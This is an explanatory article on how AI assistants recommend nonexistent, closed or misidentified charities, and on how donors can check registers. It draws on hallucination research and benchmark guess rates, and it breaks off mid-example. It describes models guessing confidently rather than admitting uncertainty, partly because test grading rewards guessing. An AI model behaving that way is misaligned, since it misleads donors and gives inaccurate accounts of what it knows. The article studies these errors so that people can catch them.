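# Nonexistent, closed and outdated charities in AI donation advice

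## How AI donation advice works and the ways it can be wrong

People who want to give to charity now ask AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, where to send the money. These systems answer questions in conversation and may also carry out tasks. Their replies to donors usually name a few charities and describe their work, but can get basic facts wrong. A recommended charity may not exist, may have closed years ago, or may be listed with another organization's registration number. No published study seems to have counted how often assistants recommend nonexistent or closed charities. The evidence consists of small tests on charities, larger tests on other kinds of question, and reasoning from how the systems work.

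### From the question to the payment page

In *The New Nonprofit Visibility Gap*, an October 2026 article in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Dunckelman and Pfeifer imagine a donor who reads about children dying from preventable causes and wants to help but doesn't know how. With a search engine, she might have spent an hour reading charity ratings and annual reports. An AI assistant gives her a single reply that names a handful of charities. She may choose one without ever opening its website, a shift that fundraisers discuss in NonProfit PRO's *How AI Search Is Changing Donor Discovery for Nonprofits*.

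She can then open the charity's site, from a link in the reply or by searching for the name, and fill in the donation form herself. An assistant that controls a web browser can do most of that for her. *I Donated to Sherrod Brown via ChatGPT* (Hodges, 2025) records the steps ChatGPT took when Hodges asked it to give $50 to a politician's campaign. The agent searched for the candidate's website, found the $50 button, clicked through to the card form and handed control back so that he could enter his details, using a temporary virtual card that expired after one charge. A charity's donation page works in much the same way. The search is the step to worry about, because every later step depends on the agent having found the right site.

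In September 2026, a donor in Britain set up a monthly gift to Trussell, a food bank charity, by chatting with an AI agent on the website of the payments company GoCardless. According to *First AI agent donation made to a UK charity* (Lake, 2026), the agent explained Trussell's work and asked for bank details, while the donor chose between £5, £10 and £15 a month and authorised the Direct Debit. The conversation was apparently about Trussell from the start, so the agent had little chance to pick the wrong charity. It could still have misdescribed Trussell's work, and a Direct Debit repeats a mistaken gift every month until somebody cancels it.

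OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, a more general way for agents to pay, on 13 November 2026, at first for Pro subscribers in the United States. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) describes how the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with something like a fingerprint scan. This confirms that the cardholder agreed to pay, but not that the payee is the charity she had in mind or that the charity is still running. One speaker in NonProfit PRO's article pictured a donor telling ChatGPT to give to "an organization on ovarian research" and letting the software choose. The donor would then be approving a payment to a charity she had never looked up.

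### Where the answer comes from

An assistant can get a charity's name and details from the model's memory, from web pages it fetches while answering, or from a connected database.

Memory here means what the model retains from its training. Hollander and Meyers Emery (2025), who work at Candid, a US nonprofit that collects data on other nonprofits, explain how this works for nonprofits in *What AI says about your nonprofit online*. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text by training on an enormous amount of existing text. Given the words "Candid's mission statement is", it will produce something resembling Candid's mission page, because it has probably trained on that page. It has no entry for Candid to look up. Developers also don't refresh the training text often, so the answer may leave out a recent programme. For the same reason, it may include a programme that ended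 recently.

The second source is retrieval, which means fetching pages or records while answering. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT "may" search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, so a donor can't assume that it searched. When it searches, it typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries, sends them to search companies, and may send narrower ones after reviewing the results. The queries can reflect the donor's approximate location and, if she has turned the feature on, facts that ChatGPT has saved about her, so two donors who type the same question may get different charities. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

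A web page that an AI tool fetches is only as reliable as its author. Joey and Lorenzo, who tested several assistants on questions about giving and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that ChatGPT had based a large part of one answer on a single website's ranking of the "world's best" charities. They considered the site's quality questionable and suspected that ChatGPT used it partly because of its plain-English address and clear headings. In another small test, Hollander and Meyers Emery asked free AI tools whether Candid and ten other nonprofits deserved support. These tools relied on better material, mainly Form 990, the annual return that many US nonprofits file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). They also often treated jokes as facts, though the write-up gives no error counts.

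Official records can also be out of date. According to Giving Compass' *What Nonprofits Need to Know About Digital Visibility*, a nonprofit above a certain size files its Form 990 once a year, the IRS adds it to a public database, other websites build profiles from the database, and AI tools read those profiles along with the charity's own site and any press coverage. If a closure is reported only through these filings, the news could take a year or more to reach an assistant, even one that fetched the charity's profile that morning.

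An assistant connected to a database can query its records directly. In December 2025, Candid announced a connector for Anthropic's assistant Claude (Gleave, 2025, *A new way to access nonprofit data*). According to Anthropic's *Using the Candid Connector in Claude*, it lets Claude search over 1.9 million nonprofits and foundations by name or registration number. One of the sample requests in Anthropic's *Candid* is for the registration numbers of homeless shelters in Brooklyn. A database is useful for this because a model working from memory can easily get a digit wrong. Coverage is best for US organizations, though, and Anthropic notes that some organizations aren't in the database at all, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that a charity is fictional. Organizations that assess charities can also build assistants on their own material. For example, BBB Wise Giving Alliance's AskGive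 answers from the group's own charity reports and donor guidance.

A single reply can take a charity's name from memory, its description from a web page and its number from a database, and the donor often can't tell which is which. Citations only partly solve this. Popular Science cites a May 2026 study of tens of thousands of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, in which the cited pages failed to support 11% of the results. Those were general searches, so the figure is weak evidence about charities in particular, but someone who reads only the summary can't tell when the cited pages don't support it.

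### Registers, numbers and ratings

A register is an official list of charities that a tax authority or charity regulator keeps. The IRS keeps the main one in the United States, and the Charity Commission keeps the one for England and Wales. A registration number identifies a charity in a register, and in the United States this is the nine-digit Employer Identification Number (EIN). Numbers identify charities more reliably than names because each number belongs to one organization, while charities change their names and often have similar ones.

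An evaluator is an organization that rates, accredits or recommends charities. Charity Navigator rates many US charities, GiveWell recommends a short list based on estimates of how much good a donation does, and BBB Wise Giving Alliance accredits charities that meet its standards.

A charity's legal status and its rating are separate, and one can change without the other. Legal status is a matter of record and covers whether, on a given date, the authorities recognise an organization as a charity and whether gifts to it qualify for tax relief. A rating is an evaluator's judgement, made by a particular method at a particular time. Many lawful charities have no rating, and a charity that has lost its tax exemption may still have a high score from three years ago on a web page. An assistant that finds that score can't tell from it whether the charity is still exempt.

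Candid awards "Seals of Transparency", from Bronze to Platinum, according to how much information an organization has shared. An assistant that presents a Platinum seal as a top rating is wrong, even though the charity and the seal are both real. Assistants can also misinterpret missing information. Small US nonprofits often file only Form 990-N, a very short return with no detailed finances. Hollander and Meyers Emery found that AI tools frequently treated this gap as a lack of transparency, and only one tool explained the real reason for it.

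### The kinds of error

Every charity, number and date in this table's examples is invented.

| Error | What is wrong | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nonexistent charity | No legal body, register entry or real informal group matches the name | "The Harrowmere Infant Fund treats malaria in Chad." There is no such fund. |
| Misidentified charity | A real charity appears with another's number, website, programme or history | The reply describes Quillmoor Trust, a literacy charity, and links to Quillmoor Foundation, a hospice. |
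| Wrong number | The name is right and the registration number isn't | The reply gives Oakfold Pantry's EIN as 00-1234567. The last two digits should be 76. |
| Defunct charity | The organization has dissolved, merged away or stopped operating | "Tillbrook Shelter houses 200 families a year." It closed in 2021. |
| Lapsed status | The charity has lost its registration or tax exemption, whether or not it still operates | "Gifts to Pellam Youth Strings are tax-deductible." They stopped being so in 2024, though the orchestra still plays. |
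| Ended programme | The charity is running but the programme isn't | "$30 to Corranby Aid buys a month of school meals." Corranby Aid now only trains teachers. |
| Stale rating | An old score or recommendation appears as current | "Wexcombe Relief has four stars." It had four in 2022 and has two now. |
| Working charity called closed | The reverse error | "Marrowby Reach shut down in 2020." It moved to a new office. |

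The categories overlap a little. A wrong number is also a misidentification if it belongs to another charity, but not if it belongs to nobody. Mergers are also hard to classify, because the old legal body has gone but its staff and programmes may be continuing under a new name. Either "it closed" or "it is still helping people" can therefore mislead.

AI answers about charities can be wrong in at least two broad ways. Giving Compass tells nonprofits that some AI answers about them are a few years out of date and that others mix in details from a similar-sounding organization, but it gives no figures.

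### Which errors a donor would notice, and what they cost

Nobody seems to have tested which of these errors donors catch, so any ranking of how easy they are to catch has to be based on what a donor would need to check. The NonProfit Times' *AI Generated Info Not Swaying Some Donors* reports a poll in which 59% of Americans said they usually ask questions or look for information before contributing. About four in ten didn't say so, and they might not notice even an obvious error until the payment fails.

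A nonexistent charity is probably the easiest to notice, because a donor who looks for its website usually won't find one. A defunct charity is the next easiest. Its site may be down or carry a closing notice, although websites can outlive the organizations behind them. Pages on donation platforms presumably can too, and 62% of platform users said that a charity's presence on a well-known platform would increase their trust in it, according to The NonProfit Times' *Donors Want Giving Platforms To Be Accurate, Transparent, Consent Of Charities* (2026). To notice that a programme has ended, a donor has to read the charity's current pages more closely, and to notice that a rating is out of date, they have to check the evaluator's website.

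A wrong registration number or a lapsed status is even harder to notice. The charity's website can look normal, and the donor will find the error only by checking a register, which she may have no reason to do before tax time. Misidentification is harder still because the organization is real. Its website works, the payment goes through and a receipt arrives, but it isn't the organization she meant to support. The hardest error to notice is a working charity described as closed, because a donor who reads that a charity has shut down will move on to the next name.

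Misidentifying a charity is the most costly error, or close to it, because the whole gift can go to the wrong recipient. A wrong charity number can have the same effect if a payment form uses it to select the charity, but is otherwise close to harmless. A nonexistent charity usually wastes a few minutes of the donor's time, but if a fraudster has built a site under the invented name, she can lose the entire gift and her card details. A payment to a defunct charity may fail, or the money may reach a successor or whoever still controls the account. If a charity's status has lapsed, the donor typically loses her tax relief. If the advice relies on an ended programme or a stale rating, the money reaches the charity she chose, but her reason for choosing it no longer holds. When an assistant wrongly says that a charity has closed, the donor loses little but the charity loses a gift, perhaps many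 if the assistant repeats the claim to everyone who asks.

If a donor has time for only one check, the best is probably whether the name, number and website all belong to the same organization. A mismatch is costly, and very little else would reveal it.

### Disagreement about causes

A donor may also think an assistant's advice is bad because it favours malaria nets over the local animal shelter, or the other way round. That is a disagreement about which causes deserve money, and it shouldn't count towards an error rate. Readers of tests of assistants can easily confuse such disagreements with errors. Joey and Lorenzo gave Grok an average score of 3.7, against 2.9 for Gemini and 2.8 for ChatGPT, largely because Grok mentioned more material related to effective giving, the idea that donors should look for the charities that do the most good per dollar. An assistant could score well on that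 scale while recommending a charity that closed last year.

An assistant can misstate a charity's overhead, the share of its spending that goes on administration and fundraising. Hollander and Meyers Emery also complain that AI tools often treat low overhead as a good sign, which they consider a misconception. The first is a factual error, while the second is a dispute about what makes a charity good. Recommendations also involve both facts and judgments. A claim that GiveWell recommends a charity can be checked against GiveWell's current list, but no list can settle whether that charity is the best one for children.

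## Why assistants invent charities or describe old versions of them

An invented charity is usually a guess, whereas an assistant that recommends a shelter that closed in 2021 may be repeating something that was true in 2020. The two errors need different remedies. A model that answers "I don't know" more often will invent fewer charities, but it may still describe the closed shelter, because nothing in its training marks that description as doubtful. Other errors occur when an assistant mixes up names and attaches a true fact about one organization to another.

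### Facts that follow no pattern

A language model can add two numbers it has never seen together, because addition follows rules. But a model that hasn't seen a small food bank's nine-digit registration number can't work it out, because the number doesn't follow from the food bank's name, town, work or anything else about it. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala call such facts arbitrary, and their paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains why models get them wrong. In this literature, to hallucinate means to produce a plausible but false statement.

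Large charities have arbitrary registration numbers too, but far more text repeats the basic facts about them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3, then one of the best open models, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in the autumn. They also asked three popular assistants for the title of his dissertation, without web search, and got three different titles and three different years, all wrong. Those were models of spring 2025, and newer ones recall more, but the amount written about a village hospice is still much closer to the amount written about Kalai than about Einstein.

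A model can invent charities when a donor asks for more than exist. Suppose a donor asks for three charities that teach blind children to swim in one rural county, and only one exists. Charity names draw on a small stock of words (hope, children, trust, foundation), so a model can easily produce two more that sound right. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a sentence that begins "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named", which a model can complete even though no true ending exists.

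### What facts seen once reveal

Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, a model must make such errors at a rate that can be estimated by counting the facts that appear exactly once in its training text.

Suppose the training text contains ten statements that each give a charity's registration number. Six are about one famous charity, and the other four are about four different small charities. So 40% of the statements give a number that appears only once. A statistical method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this share to estimate the chance that the next statement would be about a charity the text hasn't covered yet. The reasoning is that if new charities keep turning up, there are probably many more to come.

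A model that imitates this text well will therefore state a number for an unfamiliar charity about 40% of the time. Nearly all of these statements will be false, because the model has no basis for choosing among a billion nine-digit numbers. Its error rate will be near 40%, the same as the share of facts seen once.

A model may perfectly recall the four small charities' numbers, even though it has seen them only once. Those four matter because they indicate how many other charities are missing.

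The argument assumes that the model is calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, roughly, if the probabilities it gives to kinds of statement match how often those kinds occur in real text. The first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text, pushes it towards calibration, because if scaling some of its probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training can easily make that adjustment.

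Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". They compared writing true statements with the easier task of sorting true statements from false ones. In the sorting task, half the statements are true and half are random falsehoods, and each is classified by whether the model gives it more than a certain probability. With some small corrections, the model's error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate when sorting. If the true statements follow no pattern and the model hasn't seen them, it can only guess when sorting and is wrong half the time, which means its writing is wrong nearly all the time.

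For arbitrary facts, they proved that with at least 99% probability

error rate ≥ S − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where S is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, W is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, N is the number of training examples and δ measures how far the model is from calibration. Suppose that S is 20%, the questions are about nine-digit numbers and the model is perfectly calibrated. The term 2/W is then practically zero. With a billion training examples, the term in N takes off half a percentage point, so the model must be wrong at least 19.5% of the time. With a million examples the same term takes off about 12 points, and the guaranteed error rate drops to about 8%.

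This bound is not useful for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a charity is still open, because W is 1, so 2/W is 2 and the right-hand side is negative. The theory is therefore much more useful for explaining wrong registration numbers than wrong claims of closure.

### How well the theory fits charities

The proofs assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that people ask about things in the same proportions as the training text covers them. None of these assumptions holds for real training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues expect this to make error rates higher than their bound, and donors who ask mostly about small charities would probably raise the rate too.

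A more serious doubt is whether charity numbers are rare enough. Kalai and Vempala thought that titles of academic articles usually appear several times in training text, since even uncited papers are listed in indexes and on their authors' CVs. They concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to invent article titles. US charity numbers may be similar, because several websites republish IRS records. But developers try to remove duplicate pages from training text, and they might easily remove near-identical charity profiles too. Nobody seems to have published a count of how often charity numbers appear in training text.

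Models have invented article titles, and lawyers who relied on invented court cases paid a $5,000 fine. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain such errors, because a model has to fit many other kinds of information into the same parameters. This explanation for wrong EINs seems at least as plausible as the theorem.

Later work also suggests that the theorem can't be used to predict an assistant's exact error rate from the share of charities mentioned once. *Innovation* (2026), another theory paper, explains that hallucination is unavoidable under the original result only when the share of missing facts exceeds the bound's own error term. In experiments, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the numerical relationship between facts seen once, calibration and hallucination varied a lot with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

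### Abstaining and looking things up

This doesn't mean that assistants have to invent charities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues describe a simple program that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. The bound doesn't rule this out because the program isn't calibrated. Real text contains many statements about things outside the database, and the program doesn't produce such statements at the same rate.

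An assistant could treat registration numbers the same way, copying them from a register and declining to give one when it finds no match. Kalai and Vempala note that looking facts up can help even if the database contains only training text, since the model no longer has to store each fact in its parameters. But the assistant can still fetch a poor or outdated page.

Developers already train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how people grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule a guess can't lower the score and might raise it, so a model that is only 5% sure of a charity's number does better on average by stating it than by admitting doubt. They reviewed ten widely used tests and found that only one gave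 any credit for admitting uncertainty.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating in each test question how sure the model must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses nine and "I don't know" scores zero. A model that is 80% sure of an EIN would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 95% it would average 0.5 points, so it should answer. A donor who is about to pay probably wants a high threshold, at least for the EIN and the website.

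### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, made a similar complaint about grading when it launched a knowledge test called AA-Omniscience. It reported that, on difficult questions, all but three of the models it tried were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Right answers raise the overall score, wrong ones lower it and refusals count as zero.

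The firm also publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, although "guess rate" describes it better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by all the responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. A guess rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the right one, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

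In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a guess rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, had a rate of 4% on the same version of the test. To find how many answers a user would see that are wrong, one also needs the share that each model gets right:

wrong answers = (1 − share correct) × guess rate

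If both models answered, say, 60% of the questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would be wrong on 0.40 × 0.59 = 23.6% of all questions and Gemini 4 Argon on 0.40 × 0.04 = 1.6%. Astra's figure depends a good deal on the assumed 60%, rising to 29.5% at 50% correct and falling to about 15% at 75%. Argon's figure would change little, since it could not exceed 4% even if Argon got no questions right.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives both shares for an earlier pair of models, Argon and GPT-6 Astra (the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra), so no assumption is needed for them. Their results come from the version of the test in use that September. The table converts all four cases into results per 1,000 questions.

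| Model and test version | Correct | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, revised test | 600 (assumed) | 236 | 164 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, revised test | 600 (assumed) | 16 | 384 |
| GPT-6 Astra, September test | 630 | 189 | 181 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September test | 500 | 75 | 425 |

Argon's guess rate was 15% in September and later 4%, but the drop doesn't show that the model improved, since the test also changed. In October, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy or were public, added others and corrected faulty ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

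GPT-6 Astra and Argon had almost the same overall scores on the September test, 43 and 42, but a donor would notice that Astra gave more right answers and about two and a half times as many wrong ones. Argon left more than 40% of the questions without a full answer. That is probably better for charity advice, provided the assistant can then look up what it couldn't recall. A low guess rate is also weak evidence of how much a model knows, since LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of 8%, far below Astra's.

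The test questions cover business, law, health, the humanities, science and software, but not charities. Leading models differ greatly in their willingness to guess on these questions, and some of that difference probably carries over to charities, but the figures don't measure how many recommended charities are wrong. Each test question also has an answer, whereas a donor may ask for three local charities where only one exists. The figures don't show how either model would respond to that request.

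### Training that stopped before the charity changed

A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. If a charity closed after that date, the model's training included nothing about the closure. The model's information also gets older for as long as people use it. If the training text ends in January 2026, the developer releases the model in June, and a donor uses it in March 2027 without a search, the donor gets information about the charity that is at least fourteen months old.

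Kalai and Vempala list outdated training text as a cause of hallucination that other researchers had already identified, but their proof leaves it out by assuming a world that never changes. Letting a model abstain when it is uncertain doesn't help much with this problem, because a model trained on forty consistent pages about a homeless shelter has strong statistical grounds for describing it confidently, even if the shelter has since closed. The guess rates above may therefore be a poor indication of how often a model will describe a defunct charity as open.

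A model may also miss a closure that happened before its training cutoff. A shelter that ran for fifteen years may have left annual reports, news stories, volunteer listings and directory entries, nearly all written in the present tense. Its closure may have produced only a notice on its website and a paragraph in a local paper. The training data would then contain far more text describing the shelter as open. Nobody seems to have tested this on charities, but it follows from how models learn, and it suggests that a model with a recent cutoff can still give an outdated answer.

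The problem is probably worse for ended programmes and old ratings. Charities often announce a new programme in a press release but end it by quietly deleting a web page. Other websites may copy a four-star rating and never check whether it has since fallen. Because these outdated statements were once accurate, they include real names, amounts and places, which make them much more convincing to a donor than a guess.

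### Two organizations with the same name

In July 2026, a Google AI Overview stated that Anna Mae's Bakery and Restaurant in Millbank, Ontario, would close for good on 31 July. The restaurant had no plans to close. CBC's *Owner of Ontario bakery 'panicked'* (2026) reported that the AI had mistaken it for an Illinois bakery of the same name, which was closing.

The owner, Amanda Herrfort, learned of the summary when somebody sent her a screenshot. Customers emailed, phoned and came in to ask whether the rumour was true. She told CTV News that the restaurant's website and ordinary search listing looked normal, so anyone who clicked through would have found no sign of a closure.

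Google said that problems can arise when the web lacks high-quality information on a topic, which may partly explain this error. Restaurants don't normally announce that they are staying open, so the Illinois announcement may have been the only page that seemed to answer the question. But that page was about a business in another country, and better information about Millbank would have helped only if the system had noticed the difference.

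A real bakery was closing, so the summary was not pure invention. The closing was also recent news, so an old training cutoff can't explain the error. To catch it, a reader had to open the announcement and see that the bakery was in Illinois. Checking that a source existed would not have been enough.

Other cases suggest that such mistakes are not limited to one restaurant. PPC Land recalls a 2025 AI Overview that gave the age of Lily Ray, a search marketing specialist, as nine because it applied details about her dog to her. It also mentions reports of AI Overviews showing wrong phone numbers for businesses even when Google's own listings had the right ones, so a correct record evidently doesn't prevent errors if the system doesn't use it. That same summer, an AI Overview described an open bookshop in Ohio as permanently closed, according to Cleveland Magazine's *Willoughby Bookstore Confronts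 Google AI Error Claiming It Was Permanently Closed*.

These are all cases from business, but charities seem at least as exposed. Many have names made of common words, and a national charity may share most of its name with dozens of separate local ones. A model trained on pages about a Hope House in Ohio and a Hope House in Oregon learns from both what tends to follow the words "Hope House". A search for the name can also return pages about both, and the assistant may combine them into one description. Adding the town to the question should help. Adding the registration number helps more, provided it comes from the charity or a register, because an assistant that has confused two charities may give the wrong one's number.

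### Tracing an error to its cause

Asking the same question again in a new conversation is an easy way to spot a guess. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays showed that it was guessing, and several research groups have used inconsistent answers to detect hallucinations. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that a model is right, since it can repeat an outdated description or a mixed-up name every time. The causes in this table are the first ones to suspect, and more than one may apply.

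| What the error looks like | Likely cause | Check that exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A charity with a plausible name but no website, address or news coverage | A guess, often because the request asked for more charities than exist | Search the register for the name, then ask the assistant for its source |
| A registration number that changes when the donor asks again | A guess at an arbitrary fact | Look up the charity by name in the register and copy the number from there |
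| A number that belongs to a different charity | A guess, or two charities with similar names | Enter the number in the register and compare the name and town |
| A detailed, convincing description of a charity that has closed | The training text ended before the closure or barely mentioned it | Look for a closing notice and check the charity's current entry in the register |
| An ended programme or an old rating in the present tense | Old training text, or an old page that the assistant fetched | Find the date on the charity's or evaluator's own page |
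| Mostly correct details with the wrong town, founder or history | Two organizations with similar names | Open the cited pages and check that they all concern the same organization |
| A report that a working charity has closed | A closure elsewhere under the same name, or a misread page | Find the closure notice, check the place it refers to, and telephone the charity |

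## Checking that a recommended charity exists and may receive gifts

A donor can check most recommended charities in a few minutes using an official register, and shouldn't rely on the assistant for any part of the check, because the name, number and link it gives can agree with each other and all belong to the wrong charity. The steps go in this order:

1. Find the charity's exact legal name. It is usually in the small print at the foot of its website or on an old receipt.
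2. Look up that name in the register for the charity's country and copy the number from the entry. If the assistant gave a number, enter that as well and see whose it is.
3. Compare the name, town and website in the entry with the assistant's description.
4. Read the charity's status, and check when it last filed accounts or a return.
5. Open the charity's website from the address in the register and find the donation page from there, not from the link in the assistant's reply.

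Looking up a charity can be awkward because its legal name may differ from the one it uses publicly. According to the IRS's *The Tax Exempt Organization Search Tool*, the search covers legal names and any "doing business as" names that organizations have filed, but not popular names. The IRS suggests putting part of the name in quotation marks and leaving out common words such as "the" and "foundation". Canada Revenue Agency's *Search tips for the List of Charities* also recommends typing only part of the name.

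The last step protects against imitation websites. Australia's charity regulator, the Australian Charities and Not-for-profits Commission (ACNC), warns that scammers have set up fake sites for well-known charities, particularly after natural disasters. It points donors to the web address in its register. The IRS's lists give a charity's town but not its web address, which a US donor can usually find in the charity's latest return.

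### What the registers show

The IRS tool searches several sets of records, two of which matter most to donors. Publication 78 data lists organizations that can receive tax-deductible gifts, and the IRS allows donors to rely on it. The Auto-Revocation List names organizations that lost their tax exemption because they filed no annual return or notice for three years in a row. The IRS posted new versions of both on 11 November 2026. It also updates a master file of exempt organizations on the second Tuesday of each month, according to its *Exempt Organizations Business Master File Extract Dataset Guide* (2026). A charity whose status changes just after an update can therefore appear with its old status for about a month.

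A charity that stops operating without telling anyone can appear active for much longer. Suppose a small charity closes this way in January 2024 and files no more returns. If its accounts follow the calendar year, it misses the returns due in May 2024, May 2025 and May 2026, and loses its exemption only at the third. The IRS tool would show it as eligible for gifts for more than two years after it closed. The date of its last return would reveal the problem. A two-year-old return may just reflect slow filing, but a longer gap is a good reason to telephone the charity.

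An entry in the master file doesn't guarantee that gifts are tax-deductible either. According to the IRS's 2025 figures in Nonprofit Issues' *IRS exempt organizations reach nearly 2.1 million*, 1.6 million of the more than 1.9 million organizations exempt under section 501(c) of the tax code are charities. The rest include social clubs and trade associations, and donors usually can't deduct gifts to them.

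For England and Wales, the Charity Commission's *Search the register of charities* shows each charity's activities, trustees and finances, and any action the Commission has taken against it. Under Part 4 (*Registration and names of charities*) of the Charities Act 2011, the Commission must remove from the register a charity that "has ceased to exist or does not operate". But it often learns of a closure only when the trustees report it, and removal can then take up to three months, according to the government's guide *Remove a charity from the charities register*.

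Canada's register is more up to date, since the tax authority updates it every business day. Its search shows only charities with the status "Registered" unless the user changes the setting, so a charity that has lost its registration can seem never to have existed. Future of Good's *Why and how many charities lost their status* reports more than 4,000 revocations in 2023 and 2024. Half of those charities had failed to file a return, 47% had given up their status voluntarily, and only about 1% had failed an audit. An assistant that treats a revocation as evidence of wrongdoing will therefore nearly always be unfair to the charity. Canada Revenue Agency's *List of charities and certain other qualified donees* also warns donors not to take current registration as proof of credibility.

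According to the ACNC, an entry in its register of Australian charities lists the charity's legal name, status, other names, website and history of changes. The entry doesn't establish whether a gift is tax deductible, and most registered charities can't offer deductions. A donor who wants one has to follow the entry's link to ABN Lookup, another government site, and check the "Deductible gift recipient status" there.

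### What a wrong number reveals

Some registration numbers contain check digits, which a computer calculates from the other digits so that it can detect mistakes. An Australian Business Number (ABN), which the charity register uses, has eleven digits, and the first two are check digits. Australian Business Register's *Format of the ABN* sets out the test: subtract 1 from the first digit, multiply each digit by a fixed weight, add the results and divide by 89. A valid number leaves no remainder. The weights are 10, 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19, so for the official example, 51 824 753 556, the sum is

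40 + 1 + 24 + 10 + 28 + 63 + 55 + 39 + 75 + 85 + 114 = 534 = 6 × 89

If an assistant changes the last digit from 6 to 7, the total becomes 553 and leaves a remainder of 19. The test catches any single wrong digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits, because neither mistake can change the total by a multiple of 89. About one in 89 made-up numbers passes.

A Canadian charity's number consists of a nine-digit business number, the letters RR and four more digits, usually 0001. The ninth digit is a check digit, which one made-up number in ten would match by chance. Debian's *bn.py*, a small program for validating these numbers, accepts 123026635 and rejects 123456783.

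The American EIN has no check digit. Its first two digits show which IRS office assigned it and the other seven are a serial number, according to the Social Security Administration. The only format test is whether the first two digits are a prefix that the IRS uses, and more than 70 of the 100 possible prefixes are in use. Charity numbers in England and Wales have six or seven digits and apparently no check digit. org-id.guide's *Charity Commission/Comisiwn Elusennau (GB-CHC)*, a reference page for people who build databases, doesn't mention one.

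A number that passes the format test can still belong to nobody, or to another organization. The IRS's *Exempt Organizations Business Master File Extract (EO BMF)* held 1,984,891 records on 10 November 2026, and there are a billion possible nine-digit numbers. If an assistant picks one at random, the chance that it belongs to a listed organization is

1,984,891 ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.2%, or about 1 in 500

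A random guess at an EIN nearly always leads to an empty search result, so when a wrong EIN turns out to be another charity's, the assistant has almost certainly mixed up two charities, and the donor should suspect the rest of the description too. Suppose assistants give 1,000 wrong EINs, of which 900 are random guesses and 100 are copied from other charities. About two of the guesses will match a listed organization, and so will all 100 of the copied numbers. Real guesses aren't perfectly random, since a model may favour common prefixes or repeat parts of numbers it has seen, but they would have to be very far from random to change the conclusion.

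The same reasoning fails in England and Wales because the Charity Commission seems to issue numbers in sequence. It registered charity 1059584 on 4 December 1996 and charity 1062636 on 4 June 1997, according to its *Governance "BREAST FRIENDS"* and *Governance BREAKTHROUGH BREAST CANCER*. The numbers rose by 3,052 in six months, or about 17 a day, a believable rate of new registrations that suggests few were skipped. A made-up number between those two would very probably belong to a real charity or to one that has since closed, and a single mistyped digit could easily lead to another charity. A matching number therefore doesn't confirm the recommended charity until the donor has also compared the name and the town.

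The Canada Revenue Agency's *Advanced search results* showed 134,958 entries across all statuses. The Australian odds in the table are based on an assumed maximum of 100,000 registered charities.

| Register | Number | Check digits | Made-up numbers that pass the format test | Chance that a made-up number belongs to a listed organization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 9 digits | None | More than 7 in 10 | About 1 in 500 |
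| England and Wales | 6 or 7 digits | Apparently none | All | High within the range already issued |
| Canada | 9 digits, RR, 4 digits | One | 1 in 10 | About 1 in 7,400 |
| Australia | 11 digits | Two | About 1 in 89 | 1 in a million or less |

### A check from start to finish

Suppose an assistant advises a donor in Leeds to support Breast Cancer Care, charity number 1017658, because it gives free support to anyone affected by breast cancer. The charity's register entry is real.

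The name and number match. The Charity Commission's *BREAST CANCER CARE* entry shows that the charity's reporting is up to date and describes it, in the present tense, as the UK's leading provider of information and support on breast cancer. According to the Charity Commission's *Governance BREAST CANCER CARE*, the tax authority recognises it for Gift Aid, the British tax relief on donations. Its registration history shows no merger or removal. A donor who checked only these entries would conclude that the assistant was right.

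The first sign of a problem is that the charity had no income or spending in the year to July 2025 or in the five years before that, according to the Charity Commission's figures. Its entry gives no website. Its address and telephone number are the same as those in the Commission's entry for *BREAST CANCER NOW*, and two of its four trustees are also on that charity's board.

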